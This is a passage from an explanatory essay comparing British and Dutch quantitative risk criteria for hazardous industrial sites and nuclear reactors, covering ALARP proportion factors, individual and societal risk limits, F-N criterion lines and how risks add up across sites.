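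*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors in HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, explained how to judge whether the cost of a safety measure was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Inspectors divided the cost per death prevented by the value that the government puts on preventing one death, which gave the proportion factor. For risks just above the broadly acceptable level, a measure was compulsory if its factor was 1 or less, and perhaps even if it was 2. For risks at the upper limit, an operator could not call the cost grossly disproportionate unless the factor was at least 10. For risks between these levels, inspectors used their judgement.

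The explosion at the invented site has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and kills 30 people. A new shutdown system that halved the frequency would prevent 0.0015 deaths a year on average, or 0.03 over 20 years. If the system cost £300,000, that would be £10 million for each death prevented. In 2008 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million, which gives a proportion factor of 6. The site is at about half the societal limit, near the top of the tolerable region, so an inspector would probably expect the company to buy the system. If it cost £600,000, the factor would be 12, and the company could probably refuse. A full calculation would also count injuries prevented and deduct any savings to the company, such as avoided damage to the plant, from the cost.

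These factors are imprecise because, as HSE warned, an estimate of an accident's frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion were ten times as frequent as estimated, the proportion factor for the £300,000 system would be 0.6, and the company would have to buy it. If the explosion were ten times rarer, the factor would be 60, and the company could easily refuse. HSE told inspectors that when the uncertainty was large, they should expect companies to take any measure that seemed reasonable on its face.

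The courts have never set a number for gross disproportion, and in 1992 HSE reported that neither it nor the industries it regulated wanted one. HSE argued that the decision is usually easier in practice than in theory because safety costs tend to rise in steps. An operator often reaches a point where the next improvement costs far more than the last one and achieves much less.

### Giving each scenario a share

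Engineers often have to judge one scenario without assessing the whole site, and a common method for this is layer of protection analysis. For example, if a tank might overflow, the analyst estimates how often the filling controls fail, then multiplies by the chance that each safeguard, such as an alarm or an automatic valve, also fails. The result is the frequency of overflows that no safeguard stops. The analyst has to compare this frequency with a target to decide whether another safeguard is needed.

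HSE's individual and societal risk limits apply to a whole facility, so they cannot serve as the target for a single scenario, as Nicholls and Smith point out in *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (2020). The usual adjustment is to divide by ten, assuming that about ten scenarios of similar size contribute to the total. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues set their targets this way in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018). For an existing site, they start in the middle of the tolerable region, which is a tenth of the limit, and then divide by ten. For a new site, where safety is easier to design in, they start from the broadly acceptable line.

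| Deaths | Limit for the whole site | Target for one scenario, existing site | Target for one scenario, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An existing site with ten scenarios exactly on target would be at a tenth of the limit, and it would take a hundred such scenarios to reach it. If a company instead set each scenario's target at a tenth of the limit, ten scenarios on target would be enough to reach it. With 25 scenarios of the same size, all could meet their targets while the site stood at two and a half times the limit. Stanley and colleagues accept that the rule is crude and will not suit every site. They also advise against using layer of protection analysis for accidents with more than ten deaths, which need a fuller assessment.

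Companies often get the adjustment wrong. The limit on individual risk is the same however many others are exposed, but some companies believe that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the figure for ten people must be 1 in a million. Others calculate the risk to a group and compare it with a limit for one person. Stanley and colleagues have seen similar sites use targets that differ by orders of magnitude, so nearly identical processes get different levels of protection for no clear reason.

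A scenario's death toll also may not show who bears the most risk. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. The site has 30 operators, who share the work over five shifts, but only eight technicians. If the accident happens, each operator has a 1 in 5 chance of dying and each technician has a 1 in 2 chance.

Engineers have turned the 50-death criterion into different limits on a whole site's expected deaths. Nicholls and Smith put the upper limit at 0.01 deaths a year, which is 50 deaths multiplied by 1 in 5,000. HSE gave inspectors a figure of 75,000 without stating the unit. It makes sense as deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year, because a site would reach that total if its F-N curve followed the criterion line up to 1,000 deaths. The 0.01 limit is right for a site with a single accident scenario that just touches the line,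 and the 0.075 limit is right for a site with accidents of every size. A site with 0.05 expected deaths a year would therefore exceed the Nicholls and Smith limit but not HSE's.

### What inspectors ask of major-hazard sites

Britain regulates chemical plants and fuel depots under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH. In England the Environment Agency enforces them jointly with HSE or, at nuclear sites, with the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The regulations require every operator to "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and inspectors interpret this as the ALARP duty where people are at risk. The regulations contain no tolerability limits.

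Operators of the more hazardous sites must submit a safety report. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* sums up part of the report's content as who might get hurt, how badly, and how many. This part has to cover groups as well as individuals. Under HSE's guidance to inspectors, the operator could then justify its precautions for each major accident by answering two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Inspectors expected more calculation in the answers the nearer a site was to the limit.

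HSE was less strict about societal risk than its 2001 criterion suggests. In the guidance it called the region above the line "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable, and said its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It expected operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and larger ones when old plant wore out. This is hard to reconcile with the other circular, in which HSE told inspectors that an operator must adopt a measure if either individual or societal risk made it reasonably practicable.

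O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, reports HSE's estimate that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 COMAH sites exceeded the criterion, though he describes the criterion as the frequency of accidents that could harm 50 people, not kill them. When HSE held a consultation in 2007, most respondents wanted societal risk to count in decisions about safety measures and planning. The chemical industry objected that overly strict criteria could put British companies at a disadvantage. According to Stanley and colleagues, the government had still not decided in 2018 how to include societal risk in these decisions. A site that exceeded the criterion could therefore expect closer scrutiny from inspectors, but the criterion did not by itself force the site to close.

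HSE has since withdrawn both circulars. The 2001 document remains available, but HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes it as a guide to HSE's own decisions, "not a guide to making a risk assessment". To fill the gap, regulators and companies have been writing a common guideline since 2021 through the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum. Its method again assesses the whole site. As Neilson and Nicholls's *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* explains, the operator first lists the major accident scenarios and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. It then adds up the risks from all the scenarios to find the total risk to the most exposed workers and neighbours, draws one F-N curve for the site, and tests both against HSE's criteria. It then considers further measures for each scenario.

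Some operators proposed dividing the highest individual risk by the number of shifts or teams, because no one person is always on site. This is reasonable if the figure is for a post that somebody occupies day and night. If the figure already reflects one person's working hours, dividing it counts their time off site twice. Neilson and Nicholls report that the working group agreed how to treat such divisions, but do not give the rule.

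The draft was open for comment until 27 February 2026, according to CATCH (2025), an industry training and networking body. Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* reported that publication was expected later in 2026, and that the regulator would then expect sites to meet the guideline.

### Building near a hazardous site

HSE also advises local planning authorities on whether to allow new buildings near hazardous sites. To do this, it estimates the yearly risk of a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast pressure or toxic gas, which could kill susceptible people and would severely distress or injure most others. HSE draws contours around the site where this risk is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million, which mark the edges of the inner, middle and outer zones.

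For most housing, HSE advises against any significant development where the risk is above 10 in a million and does not object where it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers the size of the development, how many people would live there and how vulnerable they would be. HSE uses the contour for a risk of 0.3 in a million when advising on very large developments and places with many highly susceptible people, such as hospitals. This contour also marks the distance within which the planning authority must consult HSE. The authority makes the final decision and can weigh HSE's advice against the benefits of the development.

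These figures are much stricter than the limit for members of the public, which is 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses is cheap compared with altering an existing site. As a result, a family may already live where the plant has a 50 in a million chance of killing them each year, while HSE would advise against building a housing estate next door.

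O'Donnell points out that HSE's advice on a new development takes account of the people who would live there but not of those who already live nearby. HSE therefore judges the fifth housing estate around a chemical works much as it judged the first, although an accident could now kill many more people.

### Splitting a site to meet the limit

A company could meet HSE's criterion by splitting its plant, the manoeuvre that Baybutt described. Suppose the company with ten hazards, each at 5 in 100,000 a year, sells three of them to one firm and three to another. The three owners now have totals of 20, 15 and 15 in 100,000. None exceeds the limit of 20, but the neighbours still face a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an accident that kills at least 50 people.

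This can happen even when no company is trying to evade a limit. The Joint Research Centre's *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (2012) notes that several companies now often share sites that once had a single operator. Several companies also operated at Canvey. The 2001 line is ten times stricter than the 1991 line, which was drawn from Canvey's combined risk, so it would take ten neighbouring companies, each exactly on the 2001 line, to bring a district's combined risk up to the 1991 line.

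Developers can divide a housing proposal in a similar way. O'Donnell warns that this "salami slicing" could produce inconsistent decisions if the regulator gives large accidents extra weight. For example, if the measure squares the number of deaths, an estate where 200 people could die scores 40,000 for a given accident frequency, but two applications for half the estate score 10,000 each, or 20,000 together. Without the extra weight, the two halves would add up to the same score as the whole, though each might still pass a threshold that the whole would fail.

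HSE's footnote partly answers this objection. It treats an activity as single if its risk "is assessed as a whole", and gives one company's control of a site only as an example. A regulator could therefore keep treating a divided site as one activity, though the footnote does not require it to. Each new owner would also still have the ALARP duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution. But that duty is weaker if inspectors judge each part alone. Each part's risk is further below the limit than the whole site's was, so inspectors would accept a lower proportion factor as grossly disproportionate, and an owner could refuse some measures that the original company would have had to adopt.

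The more direct remedy is to add up the risks from neighbouring sites. HSE's guidance described safety reports that identified nearby installations where an accident could start or spread, but it did not ask operators to combine their F-N curves. *Cover Note* (2026), from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), proposes adding a section on cumulative risk to the HSA's planning guidance. The section would make clear that a development may be acceptable on its own but unacceptable alongside several similar ones.

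## Dutch external safety limits

"External safety" is the Dutch term for the safety of people who are near a dangerous activity but not taking part in it. In 1989 the Dutch government set a ceiling on the risk that one person could face from all dangerous sources combined, whoever owned them. The British limits include no such ceiling. The Dutch ceiling never came into general use for industrial sites, but the limit on risk from a single site became law in 2004.

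### Where 1 in a million came from

The Netherlands has little room to keep factories away from houses. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history covering 1970 to 1990, describes a public argument in 1975 about letting tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour. Some people predicted explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb, which created a demand for numerical estimates of the risk. In the same year, an explosion at Beek killed 14 people at a plant owned by DSM, which also owned part of the Flixborough works. Consultants later did a Dutch study similar to the Canvey one in the industrial area around Rotterdam.

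In 1983 the research institute TNO published a study of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which Dutch filling stations sold as a motor fuel. TNO used three measures: the risk to a person at a given place, the chance of an accident killing a given number of people, and expected deaths per year. When the government wrote its legal criteria in 2004, it used only the first two.

The figure of 1 in a million has no agreed origin. In 1972 Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, started from the flood risk that Parliament had accepted for coastal areas, which was one flood from the sea in 10,000 years. If a flood killed one inhabitant in 1,000, each person's risk would be 1 in 10 million a year, which he considered negligible. In the United States, a committee of the Food Safety Council proposed a lifetime risk of 1 in a million as "near-zero". The same number then appeared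 in many other fields. It became much less strict when it was applied per year, because a yearly risk of 1 in a million comes to about 80 in a million over a life of 80 years.

### The combined limit of 1989

The government wanted one approach to dangers as different as explosions, carcinogens and radiation. It sent its statement, *Premises for Risk Management*, to Parliament as an appendix to the national environmental plan. According to *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997), the statement distinguished a maximum permitted risk from a negligible one, and risks between the two had to fall to the negligible level within a generation. As written, this was more demanding than the British ALARP duty, which takes cost into account.

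The maximum for one source was a 1 in a million chance of death a year, according to a 2003 review by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. *Cumulatie in risico- en veiligheidsvraagstukken* (Kleinjans, Ale and à Campo, 2016), a study of accumulated risks for the infrastructure ministry, reports that the statement also limited each person's combined risk from all sources to ten times the maximum for one. The combined limit was thus 1 in 100,000 a year.

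The government used the same two figures in its 1990 radiation policy. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiological protection* (1994), the government started from 1 in 100,000 for all radiation sources together and divided by ten to get the limit for a single source. This meant 0.4 millisieverts a year for all sources and 0.04 for each. Dividing by ten keeps total exposure within the overall limit only if nobody is exposed to more than ten sources at the limit. British engineers make a similar assumption when they divide a site's limit by ten to get a target for one accident scenario.

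A person's risk can exceed one of these limits but not the other. Vaas, Blaauboer and Leenhouts (1990) found that a phosphorus plant, the phosphate fertiliser industry and the gas mantles used in lamps each exposed some people to a radiation risk above 1 in a million a year, but the highest total from all sources was 5 or 6 in a million, or 8 in a million for someone who combined the worst location with the worst habits. Conversely, twelve sources at 0.9 in a million would each comply but add up to 10.8 in a million.

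Adding up such different risks also mixes different kinds of death. For industrial accidents, the Dutch count only deaths within 24 hours (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013, *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*), while the radiation figure covers cancers that may appear decades later. The Health Council objected that equal probabilities of death do not give equal protection when the harms differ so much. It also noted that the radiation policy ignored benefits. The policy treated any use of radiation that broke the limit as unjustified, however valuable, whereas the International Commission on Radiological Protection compares benefits with costs.

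### What became of it

Within a few years, the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament, debated a proposal to raise the radiation limits to 0.1 millisieverts for one source and 1 millisievert for all sources. By the government's earlier conversion, these doses meant risks of 2.5 and 25 in a million. One member, Vos, feared that the proposal would encourage other industries to bargain over their own limits.

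For industrial sites, officials experimented with zones that covered noise, smell and major accidents together. According to Kleinjans and colleagues, authorities let a site exceed one standard if it was well inside another. Companies often used up that spare room later, and the area then no longer met the original aim. Planners also used the outermost of the separate contours as the boundary instead of adding up the risks, so a house just outside the contours of two plants could face nearly twice the limit.

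In a 2004 policy paper, the government acknowledged that discussions of risk had neglected accumulation, partly because accumulated risk is hard to map and partly because nobody had settled which source should be responsible for the total. Suppose eleven plants each expose a house to a risk of 1 in a million a year. Each plant is within its own limit, but the total exceeds the combined ceiling, and closing any one plant would bring it down to that ceiling. The government could require the newest plant to reduce its risk, share the reduction equally or look for the cheapest improvement, but a limit on the total does not determine which. In the 2004 paper, the government suggested building safety factors into each estimate instead. Kleinjans and colleagues reply that this conflicts with everyone involved strongly wanting estimates to be as accurate as possible.

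They found that by 2016 the combined risk from several sites usually played no part in permit decisions. Authorities could draw a joint safety contour around an area with several dangerous sites, taking accumulated risk into account, but they did not have to. If they drew one, they had to test new permits against it. The 2010 external safety plan for Chemelot, an 800-hectare chemical complex in the south close to several densely populated towns, does not mention accumulated risk.

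### Enschede and the 2004 Decree

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede. Mott MacDonald's *Report External Safety* (2026), a study of possible sites for a Dutch nuclear power station, lists the disaster among its examples of industrial accidents. The explosions killed 23 people, injured 950 and destroyed 400 homes. They spread from a building to illegal shipping containers, and people felt the largest 50 kilometres away.

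At the time, 1 in a million was government policy but had no legal force. PBL reported in 2003 that at least 37,000 residents faced a higher risk, including 14,000 near LPG stations and 19,000 near airports. In its next environmental plan, in 2001, the government promised every resident a minimum level of protection. It also wanted authorities to explicitly weigh the chance of an accident with many victims and to justify their decisions.

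The External Safety (Establishments) Decree of 2004 made the limit on individual risk binding. Authorities could not allow houses or schools where the individual risk from a site exceeded 1 in a million a year. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that authorities refused permits both for new buildings in the area above this limit and for changes to a plant that would extend that area over existing buildings. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, TU Delft gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year in existing situations, with 1 in a million as the aim.

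*Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) describes the limit as a black-and-white criterion. A small shift in the risk contour could determine whether a house was legal. Analysts using different software got different contours, so the government prescribed a single program.

The Dutch limit of 1 in a million is 100 times stricter than the British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for a neighbour, and equals the level below which HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable. TU Delft calculates that lifelong exposure at the Dutch limit shortens an average life by about one day. The house near the invented site, at 18 in a million, would be well within the British ceiling but 18 times over the Dutch limit. British planning advice is closer to the Dutch rule, since HSE may object to large housing developments wherever the risk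 of a dangerous dose exceeds 1 in a million, but that advice does not protect people in existing houses.

The Dutch made an exception for airports. PBL notes that a new aviation law limited the risk near them to 1 in 100,000, ten times the general limit.

### A reference value for large accidents

The government treated societal risk differently. In a letter to Parliament, the Dutch government explained that it had chosen a duty to justify the risk instead of a hard legal standard. The authority that granted the permit or approved the building plan had to weigh the benefits of the activity against the risk. For this it had a reference value,

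F = 0.001/N²

which it applied to each establishment. An accident with ten or more deaths could happen once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. If a site exceeded the value, the authority could still approve it by giving reasons. If a site was below the value, the authority had to give reasons all the same.

The line is ten times lower than HSE's 0.01/N at one death, 100 times lower at ten deaths and 1,000 times lower at 100. The invented site with four hazards shows what this does:

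| Deaths, N or more | Site's frequency per year | British line | Dutch line | Site's frequency divided by the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| 30 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 144 |
| 60 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 216 |
| 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 400 |

The site meets the British criterion but fails the Dutch one at every number of deaths. In Britain, the company would look first at the explosion, because the site comes closest to the limit at 30 deaths. In the Netherlands, it would look first at the toxic release, which exceeds the limit by the most. The company would have to make that release 400 times rarer, or once in 40 million years. A Dutch authority could decide that the site's benefits justified exceeding the societal criterion, but it could not make the same exception for the house, where the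 individual risk is 18 in a million.

According to Jonkman and colleagues, the reference value began as a rule for LPG stations, and the government later extended it to every site under the European directive on major accidents. They point out that the same value therefore applies to sites of very different size and character, although reducing risk costs far more at some than at others. Even so, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) concluded that European practice was converging on both Dutch figures, 1 in a million for individuals and 0.001/N² for large accidents.

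The *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023), from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, sets out when an authority had to do more than report the societal risk for roads, railways and waterways. Above the reference value, the authority always had to consider safety measures and safer alternatives. Below it, the authority could skip this step if the risk was less than a tenth of the value, or if a new development would raise the risk by less than 10%. A series of small projects could therefore bring the risk close to the reference value without the authority ever having to consider measures or alternatives. For example, 18 successive projects that each raised the risk by 9% would take it from 20% of the value to 94%. The authority also looked only at the most dangerous kilometre of the route, whereas HSE treats a whole pipeline as one activity.

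### Attention areas since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the Decree on 1 January 2024 and kept the ban on housing inside the 1 in a million contour. Mott MacDonald report that the Act still allows workplaces for up to 50 people there, but bans all occupied buildings where the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000.

The new rules added "attention areas", where people in buildings may need extra protection against an accident, with separate areas for explosions, fires and toxic clouds. The explosion area extends to where the blast pressure falls to 10 kilopascals, which could still shatter windows. The fire area extends to where the heat falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre, which a person could not reasonably be expected to escape. Along transport routes, the areas have fixed widths of 200 metres for explosions, 30 metres for fires and 300 metres for toxic clouds.

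An attention area shows how far an accident could reach, but not how likely it is. If the explosion at the invented site became ten times rarer, its contribution to the F-N curve would fall by a factor of ten, but its attention area would stay the same. Planners can therefore use the areas without relying on an estimate of a very small frequency. Where two areas overlap, either accident could reach the residents, but planners cannot add the areas up to find the residents' total risk.

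Mott MacDonald used both kinds of map to compare locations for the nuclear power station. At one location near Terneuzen, the firm recommended arranging the site so that the plant lay outside an explosion attention area. It also warned that the risk contours could restrict the construction site, where up to 8,000 people might work at once. The maps do not cover flying debris. In 2019, an explosion at a Philadelphia refinery threw fragments of up to 17 tonnes, some as far as 610 metres.

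### The case for a slope of −2

The usual reason for the steep Dutch line, according to Jonkman and colleagues, is that many small accidents pass largely unnoticed, while one with many deaths can shock a nation. They cite psychological research that found "dread", or the potential for catastrophe, strongly affected how people saw a risk.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences supplied a more mathematical argument, which TU Delft sets out. The committee thought that societal risk should be judged for the whole country first, because a series of local decisions could add up to something that society would not accept. It proposed the ceiling

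E + 3σ ≤ 100β

where E is the expected number of deaths per year in the whole country, σ is the standard deviation of that number, and β is a "policy factor" that is smaller for risks people do not choose. The standard deviation measures how much the yearly toll varies. It is large when deaths come in rare disasters, so the formula penalises them.

The slope follows in a few steps. Suppose the country has 1,000 identical sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The variance of the national toll, σ², is then very nearly 1,000 × p × n². If β is 0.03, the ceiling is 3 deaths. For large accidents, E is tiny compared with σ (with n = 100 on the Dutch line, E is 0.01 and σ is 1), so the condition is approximately 3σ ≤ 3. That means 1,000 × p × n² ≤ 1, or

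p ≤ 0.001/n²

which is the Dutch line. The square appears because an accident that kills twice as many people adds four times as much to the variance.

This gives a rationale for the slope, but the height of the line depends on values that seem chosen to fit. TU Delft elsewhere lists a policy factor of 0.01 for a factory or an LPG station, which would make the line nine times lower. The height also depends on the number of sites. If that number doubled to 2,000, each site's allowance would have to halve to keep the national total within the ceiling. The Dutch reference value has no such adjustment, so it does not limit the national total.

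Another advantage of a steep slope is that it limits a site's expected deaths, however large the worst accident. On the Dutch line, the limit is about 0.0016 deaths a year. This advantage does not depend on how people feel about disasters.

### The case against

The main objection to a steep line is that it can favour the option with more expected deaths. Suppose a company keeps a toxic gas in one large tank, and expects a failure that kills 100 people once in 5 million years. That is twice the Dutch reference value. The company replaces the tank with a small one and frequent lorry deliveries, and now expects an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years. The site is now exactly on the line, but its expected deaths have risen fivefold, from 0.00002 to 0.0001 a year.

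For sites with a single possible accident, the line equates one accident that kills 100 people with 100 accidents that kill ten each, or 1,000 people in all. A large accident does cause harm beyond the deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a neighbourhood and make people distrust the regulator. But public shock alone does not show that this extra harm is as bad as another 900 deaths.

Dutch flood protection suggests that aversion to mass death was not the whole explanation. Jonkman and colleagues estimated the societal risk for each area protected by a ring of dikes, then calculated the value of C, which sets the height of the limit line, that each area would need to pass with a slope of −2. For IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, where they expected a flood to kill 1,341 people on average, C would have to be 150. The industrial value is 0.001, so the risk was 150,000 times what the industrial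 line allows. Some difference is reasonable, because floods are partly natural and protection against them is expensive. But the flood committee's formula, which uses a higher policy factor for floods, gives a C of only about 0.11. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a slope of −1, the same eight areas came out worst, in a slightly different order, so the slope mattered much less for deciding where to act first than for deciding what risk was acceptable.

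### Evans and Verlander's objection

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander objected to criterion lines of any slope. A system fails if its F-N curve rises above the line at any point, so the result depends only on the curve's worst point, however far the rest of the curve lies below the line.

HSE's line, 0.01/N, illustrates the problem. System A has only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 a year. The limit at 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, so A fails, with 0.012 expected deaths a year. System B has accidents of every size from one death to 1,000, and their frequencies follow the line exactly. B passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, six times as many as A's, and its worst accident kills ten times as many people.

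Criterion lines can also produce inconsistent decisions under uncertainty. Suppose that System C's only accidents kill ten people each and occur at a rate of 1.2 in 1,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 1,000, so C fails, as A does. Now suppose an inspector knows that a plant is either A or C and thinks each equally likely. Averaging the two curves gives 6.6 in 10,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 0.6 in 10,000 for 100 or more. Both figures are below the line, so the plant passes. The inspector would therefore approve the plant before learning which system it is, but reject it after learning that it is A or learning that it is C.

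Evans and Verlander's alternative is to decide how bad an accident of each size is and then limit the expected total, or "expected disutility":

D = Σ f(N) × u(N)

Here f(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths, and u(N) is the badness of such an accident. If every death counts equally, u(N) = N and D is expected deaths. A regulator who considers large accidents disproportionately bad can choose a steeper function, such as N². The regulator can then decide how much extra weight to give large accidents separately from how much total risk to allow, whereas a criterion line combines the two decisions.

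With u(N) = N², A scores 1.2 and B scores 19.9, so B is still far worse. A's curve is higher than B's only between 84 and 100 deaths. Someone would consider A worse only if they thought nearly all the harm of an accident lay between the 84th death and the 100th.

The flood committee's reasoning also supports this kind of ceiling better than it supports a line. The variance it wanted to limit is almost exactly the sum of f(N) × N² over all the country's sites, and each of the 1,000 sites could contribute 0.001. A site with one kind of accident contributes exactly 0.001 if it is on the Dutch line. A site that follows the line from one death to 1,000 also passes, but it contributes 0.013, which is 13 times its share.

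Defenders of criterion lines can reply that a single total does not show where the danger lies. An inspector who sees a curve cross the line at 200 deaths knows to look at the toxic release, but could not learn this from the value of D. Defenders can also say that regulators would struggle to agree on u(N), because they would have to state openly how much worse one disaster is than several smaller accidents. This argument is weaker, because a regulator who chooses the slope of a criterion line makes much the same judgement less openly.

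Their best reply is that the line need not be the only test. Dutch authorities had to justify the risk whether it fell above or below the line, and British operators must reduce even risks below the line as far as is reasonably practicable. An authority that did this properly would not approve B without further scrutiny. It is less certain that authorities did so. Van Xanten and colleagues, writing for the council that advised the Dutch government on hazardous substances, found that decision-makers relied heavily on the calculated individual and societal risks, and urged them to consider other safety information as well. The objection is therefore most serious where a regulator treats the line as a fixed limit and looks no further once an activity passes. In that case, a ceiling on expected deaths or disutility would be more consistent, and the regulator could keep the F-N curve to show which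 accidents contribute most.

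## British nuclear power: one reactor or the whole fleet

The British and Dutch limits for single sites do not cap the total national risk. In 1988, in the first version of its policy statement on nuclear power, HSE proposed a limit on the total risk from one industry. It concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. In the 1992 revision, HSE dropped the industry-wide limit and went back to limiting the risk at each plant.

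### The limit of 1988

HSE reasoned that the risk from "the whole family of plants" is what matters to society, because any reactor in a programme could cause a major accident. It compared that risk with Canvey's, though the two were hard to compare. An accident at Canvey would kill people at once, while a nuclear accident would kill mostly through cancers years later and could also make land unusable. Overall, HSE treated a nuclear accident with 100 to 1,000 immediate or eventual deaths as roughly equivalent to one with more than 1,500 casualties at Canvey.

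The fleet limit of 1 in 10,000 a year was half Canvey's 1 in 5,000. HSE thought society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had some choice about accepting the risk, as it did with nuclear power.

If 20 reactors share the limit equally, each may have a 1 in 200,000 chance of a considerable accident each year. The table shows how the total changes with the risk at each reactor:

| Yearly chance at one reactor | Total for 20 reactors | Share of the fleet limit | Number of reactors the limit allows |
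|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20% | 100 |
| 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 80% | 25 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200% | 10 |

In 1988 HSE estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year for each reactor. Allowing for things it could not quantify, such as some human errors, it put the chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. If every such release counted as a considerable accident, the combined risk from 20 reactors would have been between a fifth of the limit and twice the limit. HSE's remark that 20 reactors might be about ten times less dangerous than Canvey matches the low end of that range.

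By 1992 HSE was taking more account of human error, and it estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would be about as dangerous as Canvey. That implies a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 for each reactor. If both versions referred to accidents of similar size, the 1988 limit would have allowed only 10 to 25 reactors. HSE did not give this as a reason for abandoning the limit.

Adding the reactors' risks together also doesn't account for the errors that identical reactors share. If analysts miss a flaw in the design, their estimate is too low for all 20 reactors. With 20 different designs, some estimates would be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel.

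Even the fleet limit did not cover all the nuclear risk to people in Britain. HSE meant it for a hypothetical programme of modern reactors. About 35 reactors, many of them old, were already running in 1992, and an accident at some French reactors could have affected southern Britain. HSE left both groups out and regarded their risk as one society already accepted.

### Why HSE went back to single plants

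In 1992 HSE still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors that society could tolerate, but found it "difficult or impossible" to specify one from estimates of risk alone. Nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and decisions would come one at a time on new stations that competing utilities might propose. Any judgement about the total would also have to take account of the benefits of nuclear power and the drawbacks of alternatives such as fossil fuels. HSE therefore preferred to limit the risk of a major accident at any one plant.

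Ignorance about future designs is the weaker of these reasons. HSE could not say how many reactors a limit would allow, but it could still have limited the total risk. It could have kept a limit of 1 in 10,000 while designers worked out whether that allowed ten reactors or 100.

Competition is a more serious difficulty. Suppose ten stations, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, have used up the limit. An eleventh station that is ten times safer would still push the total over it, so the regulator would have to refuse the safest station or make the owners of the older ones pay for improvements. The regulator could instead reserve a share for each of 20 expected stations. But if companies then built only nine, more than half of the limit would go unused, and those nine might have spent money on safety that the fleet limit did not require. A regulator dividing one limit among several AI developers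 would have the same problem.

HSE did tighten the standard for each new station. For Hinkley Point, Barnes had proposed that no member of the public should face a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, though it kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industrial plants in general.

### How faults add up

Nuclear engineers use a form of quantitative risk assessment called probabilistic safety analysis. As in layer of protection analysis, they multiply the probabilities along each sequence of failures. They then add the results for all the sequences that lead to a release.

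In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that supply water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the reactor fails to shut down after 1 in 100,000 of those failures. The sequence has a frequency of 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year.

In a more likely sequence, the pumps fail and the reactor shuts down correctly, but the emergency water supply does not remove the remaining heat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the emergency supply fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The sequence then has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. A second, independent supply would cut this to 1 in 100 million. But if both supplies depend on the same electrical system, and that system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the frequency is about 1 in a million. An assessor may therefore ask for one electric pump and one driven by steam.

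HSE's objective was that each reactor should have a total chance of no more than 1 in a million a year of a release that would give the most exposed person a radiation dose of 1,000 millisieverts (mSv) or more. (The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment.) The chance from any single accident sequence was to be no more than 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the total.

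HSE warned against taking the resulting total literally, because the analysts might have overlooked something. It was especially cautious about software. In 1992 it considered that no one could justifiably claim a failure rate lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for a computer-based safety system, and it insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup in modern plants.

### The present targets

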